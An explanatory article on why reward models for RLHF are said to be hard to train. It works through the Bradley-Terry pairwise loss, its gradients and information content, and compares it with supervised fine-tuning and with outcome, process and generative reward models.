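# Why reward models are hard to train: learning from the score gap between preferred and rejected answers

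## What a reward model does and why people say it is hard to train

A reward model is a language model altered to return a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and an answer to that prompt, and returns a score that represents how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. During that training the chatbot writes tens of thousands of answers or more, too many for people to score as they appear. The reward model scores them instead, after learning from judgements that people made beforehand.

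Nathan Lambert, who set up the RLHF team at the AI company Hugging Face and later wrote a textbook on RLHF, sketches the history in *RLHF 201*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. In TAMER, a 2008 system, a person scored each action of a learning agent between zero and one. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues instead showed people two recorded runs of a simulated agent and had them pick the better one. OpenAI researchers used the same kind of comparison on text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where people compared summaries of Reddit posts. They used it again in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

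### One prompt, two answers

RLHF begins with a base model, which has learned from large amounts of web text to continue whatever text it gets. In an example from the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a chat model of the same size, names Bush in a full sentence and adds his dates in office.

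Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of that change. Developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers one piece at a time. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, according to *Training Overview*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

The model can now answer questions, but some of its answers are better than others. In his course slides for *Lecture 2*, Lambert uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and adds that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator reads both and picks the first. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference pair.

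Collecting such pairs is slow. Companies write their annotators long instructions that rank aims such as factuality, helpfulness and harmlessness. In many interfaces, annotators also rate how much better the preferred answer is. On the eight-point scale that Lambert describes, 1 means the first answer is far better, 8 means the second is, and 4 or 5 means they are close. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that most developers then discard the size of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the answers came from the model in training, an earlier version of it, summaries written by Reddit users and various baseline systems. Annotators for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

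Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers, even though a mark out of ten would seem to carry more information. Part of the reason is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, an intuition that Lambert's RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts at the root of the method. But that intuition would justify marks as well as comparisons. Lambert prefers comparisons because many people tried to train reward models on ratings from 0 to 10 and it did not really work, while pairs did. He names no experiment, so this is only a practitioner's report.

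### How a language model comes to return one number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. Each layer updates each list using information from the positions before it. The last of these layers produces the hidden states, one list per token, often several thousand numbers long. An ordinary language model then uses one more layer to turn the hidden state at the last position into a value for every token in the vocabulary. These values determine how likely each token is to come next.

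To make a reward model, developers put a much smaller layer, the reward head, in that place. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products to get the score. In the usual construction that Lambert gives, the head takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and answer together, often a special token that marks the end of the text. The model works from left to right, so only the hidden state at the last token can draw on the whole answer. Because software pads short texts with filler tokens to fit several texts into one batch, the code has to find the last real token, or it will score the wrong position.

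The reward head has a few thousand weights and the rest of the network has billions, and training normally changes both. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's reward model started from the supervised fine-tuned model. It therefore began with what that model had learned about language and facts, and only had to learn how to turn this into a score that matched the annotators' choices.

In the sky example, the same network scores each answer with the prompt in front of it. Suppose it gives 0.4 to the Rayleigh answer and 0.9 to the vague one. The score gap, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, is then −0.5, so the network has the order wrong. Training with the pairwise loss, the standard objective for reward models, adjusts the weights to increase the gap. The training data contains no correct score for either answer, only the annotator's judgment of which one is better.

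### What happens to the score afterwards

The last step uses the score to train the model that writes the answers, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. The policy gets a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for both the Reddit summaries and InstructGPT. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy.

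Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves far from the model it started as. Lambert explains that, with so little preference data, the policy could otherwise drift towards anything annotators happened to like, even punctuation and odd tokens. He adds that there is little documented work on this penalty, although many practitioners know that training fails without it. The need for the penalty also shows that reward models' scores are reliable only for answers similar to those they learned from.

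A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, keep those the reward model scores highest and run supervised fine-tuning on them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Training recipes have grown far more complicated since InstructGPT. For mathematics and similar tasks, developers now often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. They still use reward models where no program can do the checking, such as for judging which of two correct explanations of why the sky is blue a reader would prefer. The last round of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that Lambert treats as a standard reference, mixes checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

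### Lambert's remark of early 2024

Latent Space released its episode with Lambert in January 2024, but he speaks of 2024 as the year to come, so the conversation is slightly older. About 47 minutes in, he says that developers cut a language model at the end so that it gives one number, feed it the chosen and rejected text together, and then have to train it to "increase the difference between these two predicted numbers". The training software updates the same parameters for both numbers at once. A few sentences later, he says that "people don't know how to train preference models particularly well now." By "preference model" he means the reward model, the term he uses in the next sentence.

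Latent Space's *The Origin and Future of RLHF*, a separate machine transcript of the same conversation, supports the wording of this passage, differing only in punctuation and small transcription errors. Where the podcast's own transcript has people trying out "different loss functions and samples", the Latent Space transcript has "ensembles" instead of "samples", which makes far better sense. An ensemble here is several reward models whose scores developers combine.

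In the episode, Lambert describes the objective as a "classifier approach" and, when he compares it with DPO, as a contrastive loss. He never calls it regression, though later retellings sometimes do. His textbook also uses "contrastive" for reward models and reserves "regression" for value functions, networks that predict how much reward is still to come. The difference matters somewhat because regression would ordinarily mean predicting a known number for each answer, which is the method with 0-to-10 ratings that Lambert said had failed.

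When Lambert explains why people do not train reward models well, he points to agreement, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. In early 2024 it stood at 65 to 75 per cent. He mentions that researchers were trying other loss functions to raise it, but he did not mainly blame the loss. He regards the low figure as a fundamental issue that goes back to what RLHF is supposed to do, though he also calls it "fine". He separately describes the model's having to push two numbers apart with one set of parameters as "fun" to think about, but he does not give this as a reason why people struggle to train it.

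Lambert takes a similar view in his later teaching material. He titles one slide "The loss is simple" and shows that the loss takes three lines of code. In the textbook, he says most of the practical work is loading the data correctly and running training across many machines. But he also notes in the slides that nobody has published a fully open reproduction of rejection sampling. This puzzles him, and he suspects that training a reward model "has some subtle tricks". He does not say what the tricks are, or whether they concern the loss, the data or the engineering.

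### What "hard" can mean

A team that says reward models are hard to train might mean any of three problems, and each requires different evidence. The following sections test all three.

The optimisation may be unstable, so that the loss jumps about or does not fall, or two runs with the same data and settings produce very different models. Of the three difficulties, this is the one we would most expect if the pairwise loss itself were the cause. The early evidence, however, points to instability in policy training rather than in reward model training. RLHFlow (2024), an open-source project, published a recipe in March 2024, two months after the podcast, that trains reward models of seven billion parameters on four A100 graphics processors. The project reported the best results on the RewardBench leaderboard among reward models built on base models of up to 13 billion parameters. It said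 open-source teams had rarely reproduced RLHF because policy training with algorithms such as PPO is unstable. Poor settings can evidently still spoil a reward model run, since an exercise in Lambert's textbook has readers vary the learning rate, the amount of data and the base model to see when the signal becomes noisy or unstable.

Even when the loss falls and the reward model ranks its training pairs correctly, its score may track something other than quality. In the sky example, the chosen answer is more accurate than the rejected one, but it is also longer (23 words against 19), more formal and more technical. A reward model that simply favoured length would rank this pair correctly, and training on the pairwise loss would reinforce that preference. Only pairs in which the better answer is shorter or plainer can correct it. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*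 (2025) says that reward models typically fit their training pairs too closely and stop reflecting people's real preferences. The paper adds that pairs written or labelled by language models often introduce a bias towards long answers. This bias comes from the data, so more careful optimisation would not remove it.

Developers may also have no way to tell whether training worked. The obvious measure is how often the reward model agrees with annotators on held-out pairs, but those labels, like the training labels, may be wrong or reflect a taste that another annotator does not share. Lambert wonders in the episode why companies do not check whether their finished models do what the annotators' instructions asked for. He guesses that it is hard to trace a model's behaviour back to the preference data, and hard to test a quality such as honesty. When he spoke, the field had no common test for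 reward models. RewardBench, which he helped to start and which his textbook describes as the first such benchmark, came out after the episode.

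## The loss that widens the score gap

The pairwise loss comes from a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Sports teams are the usual illustration. Every team has a strength, which is a positive number, and its chance of winning a match is its share of the two strengths added together:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A team of strength 3 therefore beats a team of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so the RLHF Book replaces each strength with e raised to the power of a score s. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first item's strength then gives

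P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half. *Tournesol* (2021), a paper about a platform where people compare videos, gives the usual reading of a larger difference: one video is a point above another if people are e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely to rate it the better of the two.

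### What the model assumes about annotators

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of conditions under which annotators' choices follow this curve. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator misjudges each answer's value by some amount of their own, then picks the answer that looks better. If the difference between the two misjudgements follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, a randomly drawn annotator picks the first answer with the Bradley-Terry probability. A normal distribution would give a slightly different curve, the one in a model Thurstone published in 1927. Sun and colleagues say people use the logistic version because it fits data better and makes the mathematics easier.

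The assumption of one fixed value per answer matters more. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for it. The log-odds of each comparison is the score gap it implies, and scores can reproduce all the probabilities only if these gaps sum to zero around every loop of answers, such as from A to B to C and back to A. For example, if 73 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and 73 per cent prefer B to C, each figure implies a gap of 1. A must then lead C by 2, so 88 per cent must prefer A to C. If only 60 per cent do, no three scores fit. Training will still produce scores, but they will be a compromise between inconsistent comparisons.

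Preference data are also very sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast them with chatbot arenas, where people vote on answers from competing models. One arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, which is more than enough to estimate a separate score for each model. In a preference dataset, an answer usually appears in only one pair, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Even good estimates would not provide a score for an answer that nobody had compared yet.

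In 1973, Springall published a way round this that makes the score a weighted sum of an item's measured features. Every comparison then helps to estimate the same few weights, which can be used to score items outside the data. A reward model does the same, using the hidden state as its features. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network on top of fixed features recovers the true preference probabilities as the number of pairs grows, if the true scores vary smoothly with the features and training gets close to the best possible fit. This supports the choice of objective, but in practice developers also train the language model, so the features don't stay fixed.

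### From the probability to the loss

For each pair in the data, the reward model's two scores imply a probability that an annotator would choose as the real annotator did. Maximum likelihood means finding the weights that make all the recorded choices, taken together, as probable as possible. If the pairs are independent, the quantity to maximise is the product of their probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimise. With d for the score gap, each pair contributes

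loss = −log σ(d)

and training minimises the average over the dataset. The RLHF Book points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different problem. The difference shows in confident mistakes. Lowering the probability of an annotator's choice from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changes an average of probabilities, but it doubles that pair's loss from 2.3 to 4.6.

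Some papers print a formula that looks different:

loss = log(1 + e^(−d))

This version uses the softplus function, log(1 + e^x). Since σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), its logarithm is −log(1 + e^(−d)). The minus sign in front of the first formula cancels the one in this logarithm, so the two versions are the same loss. The InstructGPT paper uses the log-sigmoid form, while *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) uses the softplus form.

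In the sky example, the gap is −0.5, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.378, and the loss on that pair is 0.974. The table gives the same quantities for other gaps. Gradient size is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens from that value.

| Score gap | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
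| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The gradient size is always 1 − σ(d), the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator rejected. Giving each answer a probability of one half produces a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Training usually starts near this value because the new reward head gives both answers similar scores. A run whose loss stays at 0.693 has not learned to order the pairs.

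Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get the strongest correction, but the gradient size never exceeds 1, so a single mislabelled pair has limited effect however far the model's scores disagree with its label. Pairs in the right order get a weaker correction as the gap widens. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls this an implicit form of hard-example mining, meaning that training concentrates on difficult cases without anyone selecting them. The gradient is 0.881 at a gap of −2 and 0.5 for a tie, so his statement that gradients are largest where the two scores are similar isn't quite right. The gradient also never falls to zero, so the loss keeps rewarding a wider gap even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

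### One subtraction, two scores

The loss depends on the difference between the two scores, so its gradients with respect to them are equal and opposite. In the sky example, both gradients have a magnitude of 0.622, and training pushes the Rayleigh answer's score up and the vague answer's score down.

Both scores come from one network, however, and training can only change them by changing its weights. For any weight θ, with s⁺ and s⁻ for the chosen and rejected scores, the chain rule gives

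gradient = −(1 − σ(d)) × (∂s⁺/∂θ − ∂s⁻/∂θ)

The bracket is how much a change in the weight would raise the chosen score, minus how much it would raise the rejected one. If a weight affects both equally, training doesn't change it. This is the arrangement Lambert described in the podcast. Training pushes the two scores in opposite directions, but the software computes only one loss and one gradient. An image classifier trains in much the same way, raising the score of the right label and lowering the others through shared weights.

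With a linear reward head the formula becomes simpler still. The score is w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w the head's weights and b a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction:

d = w·(h⁺ − h⁻)

For a given head, the loss depends only on the difference between the two hidden states, and the update to the head's weights points along that difference. If developers froze the rest of the network, the loss would be convex in those weights, w, so training could not get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one. Developers normally train the whole network, though, and deep networks have no such guarantee. Training then also moves the hidden states symmetrically, the chosen answer's along w and the rejected answer's the opposite way. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, the overall size of the head's weights stayed close to its starting value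 of 1 in four models with four random seeds each, so the wider gaps came mainly from changes in the hidden states.

One drawback of subtracting the scores is that the update depends on how similar the two answers are. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the update to the head is the gradient size from the table multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. If two answers are almost the same text, as in the paper's example of a correct program and a version with a single logical error, their hidden states are close and the two halves of the gradient nearly cancel, even when the model has the order wrong. A refusal of a harmful request and an answer to it have hidden states far apart, so they produce a much larger update at the same score gap. One step on the head changes the gap in proportion to the square of the distance, so halving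 the distance reduces the change to a quarter.

For the rest of the network, their argument gives only an upper limit on the update and needs a smoothness assumption, so they also measured gradients directly. Among pairs with nearly the same score gap, the gradient still grew with the distance between the two answers' hidden states. Across the RewardBench categories, reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the weakest gradients.

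Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, then multiplies it by a running average of that distance to keep the overall scale stable. They tested it on two base models of about two and three billion parameters, with two datasets of 80,000 pairs. It improved on the plain loss in general, and by more than 5 per cent on RewardBench's reasoning category. With the standard objective, then, the model does learn too little from some of the pairs that matter most, because the network represents right and subtly wrong code so similarly. But one extra factor recovers part of the lost performance with almost no extra computation, so the objective seems far from impossible to train.

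Hidden states also determine how training on one pair affects the scores of other answers. If the network is again frozen, a step on one pair changes a third answer's score in proportion to the dot product of h⁺ − h⁻ with that answer's hidden state. The third answer's score therefore rises if its hidden state aligns better with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a reward head to implicit reward models of the kind DPO produces. An implicit reward model has no head, and its score depends on how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the starting model.

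Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same data, with the same loss, starting from six language models of one to eight billion parameters. The models with a reward head coped better with paraphrased and translated answers. They argue that a paraphrase changes the tokens but leaves the hidden state much the same, and that the implicit models depend more on the particular tokens. On mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds, the implicit models did as well or better. Because the loss was the same for both, it can't explain the difference.

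### Two correct answers of different lengths

The effect of the subtraction is easier to see in a toy reward model with two features, length and correctness. An answer's score is its length in hundreds of words times a length weight, plus a correctness weight if the answer is correct. Both weights start at zero.

An annotator compares two correct answers, one of 200 words and one of 100, and picks the longer. Both score zero, so the gap is zero and the gradient size is 0.5. The answers differ by 1 in length, counted in hundreds of words, and by 0 in correctness. With a step size of 1, the weight on length rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the weight on correctness changes by 0.5 × 0 = 0. Another pass over the same pair would raise the weight on length by 0.378, and later passes would raise it by less each time, but none would change the weight on correctness.

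After the single step, the model scores a correct answer of 100 words at 0.5 and a wrong answer of 200 words at 1.0. The wrong answer scores higher because the model has never been trained on a pair in which correctness made a difference.

If an annotator labels this second pair and picks the correct answer, the gap is −0.5 and the gradient size is 0.622. The chosen answer is shorter by 1 and more correct by 1, so the weight on length falls to −0.12 and the weight on correctness rises to 0.62. The correct answer now scores 0.74 higher than the other. The second pair is useful because it separates length from correctness, which the first pair could not do. The first pair is now slightly in the wrong order, which is normal when a model takes large steps on single examples. Training on many more pairs would settle both weights.

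The annotator may have picked the longer answer in the first pair because it was clearer. If we add a third feature for clarity, on which the longer answer leads by 0.3, the first step raises the weight on clarity by 0.15 but still raises the weight on length by 0.5. Each weight changes in proportion to how much its feature differs within the pair, whatever the annotator's reason. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, none of them labelled "length", but the arithmetic on the reward head is the same.

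The loss does not reveal this kind of error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a systematic preference for concise answers or familiar formats. A model could fit such choices as well as possible and still rank the worse answer higher whenever the difference in format outweighed the difference in substance. Using another loss that depended only on the score gap would not have helped with the first pair, because both answers were correct and so correctness contributed nothing to the gap.

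### Classification or regression

Statisticians call this method logistic regression. Much of the confusion about reward models probably comes from this, because logistic regression is normally used for classification. Sun and colleagues note that Springall's version, which uses a weighted sum of features, reduces to classic logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences". *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* calls reward models "simply classifiers". These descriptions are compatible, and they agree with Lambert's "classifier approach".

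A spam filter that uses logistic regression computes a weighted sum of an email's features and converts it into a probability of spam. A linear reward model can be trained the same way, except that the inputs are the differences between two answers' features and the output is the probability that the first answer is better. The constant term also drops out, so swapping the answers turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3.

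Developers train the classifier on pairs of answers but then, unusually, use it to score single answers. Reinforcement learning can use these scores without a second answer or a probability. This is possible because the classifier scores each answer separately and computes its verdict from the two scores. A network that read both answers together and returned only a verdict might classify pairs just as well, but it couldn't score a single answer. The separate scores carry less information than their use suggests, because training determined only the differences between them.

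Squared error, the usual loss for training on ratings, gives each answer its own target score. If the rating is 8 and the current score is 6, the gradient has size 4 and pushes the score up. At 8 the gradient is zero, and at 9 it pushes the score back down. The pairwise loss sets no target for either answer. On a single labelled pair, its gradient always widens the gap between the preferred and rejected scores, though at a gap of 5 its size is only 0.007.

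Conflicting labels can stop the loss from widening the gap. If many annotators judge the same pair and three quarters of them prefer the first answer, the loss is lowest at a gap d of 1.10, where σ(d) is 0.75. Repeated labels therefore effectively set a target for the probability of a choice. Similar pairs with conflicting labels can have the same effect. But most preference datasets label each pair only once, and a network flexible enough to treat every pair separately then has no such target.

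A loss that compares answers can still have a stopping point. Roitman describes a hinge loss that developers use to train models that rank search results. It falls to zero once the better document scores higher than the worse one by a set amount, and the pair then has no effect on the weights. The pairwise loss for reward models is similar but smoother, and it has no cut-off.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the squared error on individual scores also lowers an upper bound on how often a model misorders pairs. For example, if every score is within 0.1 of the true rating, the gap between two scores is within 0.2 of the true gap, so any pair whose true ratings differ by more than 0.2 comes out in the right order. However, a model can order every pair correctly even when its scores are far from the true ratings.

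"Regression-like" is a fair description of the output, an unbounded number from a linear layer, and the method's proper name does include "regression". But the term is wrong about the training signal, because there is no correct score for an answer. The network has to rank two answers correctly and assign a probability to that ranking, which is easier than hitting two target numbers at once.

Sun and colleagues argue that even the probability is unnecessary. The scores only have to preserve the true order to pick out the better answer, so they propose an alternative objective that works with off-the-shelf binary classifiers. They compared classification-based reward models with Bradley-Terry ones in more than 12,000 runs, across six language models, two datasets and several levels of annotation noise, and report that the classifiers were effective. If an ordinary classifier works, reward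 models probably don't succeed or fail because of anything specific to the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Rankings of more than two answers

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several answers by treating each ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best answer from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, an answer's chance of being picked is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the answers still available.

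If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first ranks top with probability 0.665. With the first answer removed, the second beats the third with probability 0.731. The probability of the full ranking is the product, 0.486, and the loss is its negative logarithm. With only two answers, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula.

As with a pair, the gradient in the first stage pushes the top answer's score up by 1 minus its probability, or 0.335, and pushes the other two down by their own probabilities, 0.245 and 0.090. The pushes sum to zero. According to the RLHF Book, the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind.

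For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead split each ranking into pairs. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. When the developers shuffled the pairs into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, so they put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. The averaging also kept prompts with more answers from getting more weight.

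## How this differs from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also minimises the negative logarithm of a probability, but here it is the probability of the next token. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At each position, the model receives the prompt and the example answer up to that point, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that comes next in the example. If the text so far is "The sky is blue due to", the next token is "Rayleigh", and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss at that position is 1.61. Training then makes "Rayleigh" more likely there and other tokens less likely. Lambert explains in his slides that developers usually mask the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so that the model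 learns to write answers rather than prompts.

The pairwise loss and the SFT loss are both cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the data contain. Lambert describes the pairwise version as "just binary cross-entropy". It compares two answers, while the SFT loss compares all the tokens in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. The gradients are also the same size when the probabilities are equal. The model gave "Rayleigh" a probability of 0.2, so the gradient has size 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, as it would for a pair in which the chosen answer had a probability of 0.2. Like reward-model training, SFT keeps raising the probability of a token that is already at 0.99.

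The differences are in what goes into the loss and what comes out of the model.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model with pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| One training example | A prompt and one answer | A prompt and two answers |
| Target | A particular token at each position | A higher score for one answer than for the other |
| Labels, with answers of 300 tokens | 300 | 1 for 600 tokens |
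| Output layer at the start | Pretrained | New, with random weights |
| Output | Text | One number |

SFT on the Rayleigh answer would raise the probability of its tokens whether or not a second answer existed. If a developer also included the vague answer as an example, the model would learn to write "and stuff". A reward model can learn from a bad answer because the pairwise loss requires only that the other answer be better. However, the software has to run the network on both answers before it can compute the loss.

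### The count for a 300-token answer

A 300-token example answer gives SFT 300 targets. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each target could convey up to 16.6 bits, or about 5,000 bits for the whole answer. The real figure is much lower because a pretrained model already predicts most tokens well. If its average loss is 1 nat per token, each token conveys 1.44 bits and the whole answer about 430.

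A pair of 300-token answers comes with a single label, which conveys at most one bit, and less when annotators make mistakes. If they pick the better answer three times out of four, a label conveys only 0.19 bits about which answer is better.

For a given pair of answers and given weights, the label determines which of two gradient updates is applied. The two have opposite directions and usually differ in size. The label doesn't show which sentence made one answer better, whereas SFT provides a separate correction for each token position.

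Rankings help less than the number of pairs suggests. Nine answers form 36 pairs but can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits. If InstructGPT's 33,000 reward-model prompts had each come with nine answers, the rankings would have conveyed at most 610,000 bits. 10,000 example answers of 300 tokens each convey about 4.3 million bits, at 1.44 bits per token.

These counts exaggerate the disadvantage, because most of the information in an example answer concerns wording, such as whether the writer chose "due to" or "because of". The one bit in a preference label is about quality, which is what the reward model has to learn. We should still expect reward models to need many pairs, and there is some evidence that they do. *PaTaRM* (2025) calls scalar reward models, which have a reward head, "highly data-hungry". It attributes the limits of its own scalar models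 to training on a curated subset of data instead of a massive corpus.

### A new head and an unreadable output

SFT continues to train an output layer that has already been through pretraining. A reward head starts with random weights. Because training moves the two answers' hidden states apart along those weights, the first steps move them in a direction that has nothing to do with quality. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) argues that this can distort what the network learned in pretraining and make the reward model worse on texts unlike its training data. The remedy it proposes keeps the old output layer beside the new head and trains on both tasks:

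total loss = (1 − α) × pairwise loss + α × text-generation loss

The second task keeps the hidden states useful for writing text while the head learns to score, and α sets the weight of that task.

Developers can also read a fine-tuned language model's output and notice a wrong date, whereas a reward model's score of 0.4 contains nothing they can check. *CAMEL* (2026) criticizes scalar reward models for this, yet describes them as "typically efficient and stable". That is a general remark, not a measurement, but it counts somewhat against the idea that the pairwise loss makes training unstable.

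### Outcome reward models: labels on every token, no pairs

Two other kinds of reward model remove some of these differences, so they help to show which ones matter. Outcome reward models do without pairs. Developers use them mainly for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Each training example is a prompt, one solution and a label r, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The head produces a number at every token of the solution, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability pₜ that the solution will end correctly. The loss is

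loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ [r log pₜ + (1 − r) log(1 − pₜ)]

The software copies the label onto every token of the solution and masks the prompt, much as in SFT. Lambert calls this "far closer to the language modeling loss" than the pairwise objective. The early version by Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced the GSM8K set of school math problems in 2021, was even closer because they trained their model on the next-token loss at the same time. Their head had only two parameters, which rescaled and shifted the language model's existing outputs.

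A 300-token solution now has 300 targets, but they are all copies of one label, so together they still convey at most one bit. If the solution goes wrong at token 250, the first 249 tokens get the label 0 although they contain no mistake. Some correct solutions will begin with the same tokens, and the loss on those tokens is lowest when the model predicts the proportion of solutions with that beginning that end correctly. The prediction at an early token is therefore a forecast of the final result, and is little evidence of whether the reasoning so far is sound. A solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets the label 1 on every token.

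More information has to come from more labelling. Process reward models, for example, learn from a label on each step of a solution, typically "wrong", "neutral" or "right", so the labels for ten steps can convey almost 16 bits. The gain would be the same size with any sensible loss function because it comes from the annotators' extra work.

Outcome reward models do have absolute targets and train on one answer at a time, so neither pairs nor relative targets are an unavoidable part of scoring with a language model. Developers can use them because somebody can say whether a solution is correct. Nobody has an equivalent label for how clear an explanation of the blue sky is, and asking annotators for marks brings back the problems with ratings. (Some papers use the name "outcome reward model" for a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Lambert points out that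 this is still an ordinary preference reward model.)

The classifiers that Sun and colleagues proposed are a closer test on preference data, because they learn from answers one at a time. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers, then measured the improvement with a "golden" reward that stood in for true quality. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models. Part of their advantage may come from the choice of classifier, since the Bradley-Terry models all had to be small neural networks and the classifiers did not. Scoring pairs may therefore hurt performance, but the Bradley-Terry models still worked.

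### Generative reward models: preferences learned by writing

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and outputs its judgement as tokens. The simplest kind needs no training. Developers prompt a language model with instructions, a question and two answers, and it writes a short comparison that ends in a verdict, such as "A" or "B".

Developers can train a reward model that gives its verdict as a token by applying the ordinary SFT loss to that token on preference pairs. They then use the probability of the token "A" as the probability that the first answer is better. If the model writes a critique before the verdict, they often use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several judgements of the same pair, a program compares each verdict with the annotator's label, and training makes the judgements with matching verdicts more likely. A common algorithm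 for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each judgement's reward with the average reward for judgements of the same pair.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used reward models that score one answer at a time. Given a prompt, an answer and a principle, such as clarity of expression, the model predicts Yes or No for whether the answer satisfies the principle. The score is log P(Yes) − log P(No).

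This is closer to a reward head than it looks. The output layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden state for each token. When one log-probability is subtracted from another at the same position, everything the two have in common cancels. Apart from a possible constant, this leaves

score = (w_Yes − w_No) · h

where w_Yes and w_No are the output layer's weights for the two tokens. The result is a linear reward head whose starting weights come from pretraining instead of chance. Wang and colleagues accordingly class the model that answers in one token as scalar. Their generative model writes out its reasoning before it answers Yes or No.

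The researchers built the training data from HelpSteer3-Feedback, which has 40,821 samples, each with two answers and up to three written comments on each answer. A language model extracted principles from the comments and recorded whether the answer satisfied them. The researchers kept only principles that all the annotators had raised in similar words, which cut the data from 1.2 million examples to about 33,000 distinct ones. For comparison, they trained a Bradley-Terry model on annotators' preferences between the same answers.

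The Bradley-Terry model trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data, because such models are known to overfit after that. The one-token model also trained for one epoch, to keep the comparison fair, and the generative model trained for three.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| One-token Yes or No, many principles | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
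| Generative, many principles | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues made PrincipleBench from 487 human-labelled samples to cover other qualities, such as relevance and avoiding repetition. On PrincipleBench, the generative model did worse than every scalar model they tested. They suspect that it gives correctness too much weight because it started from a model trained for mathematics, code and logic.

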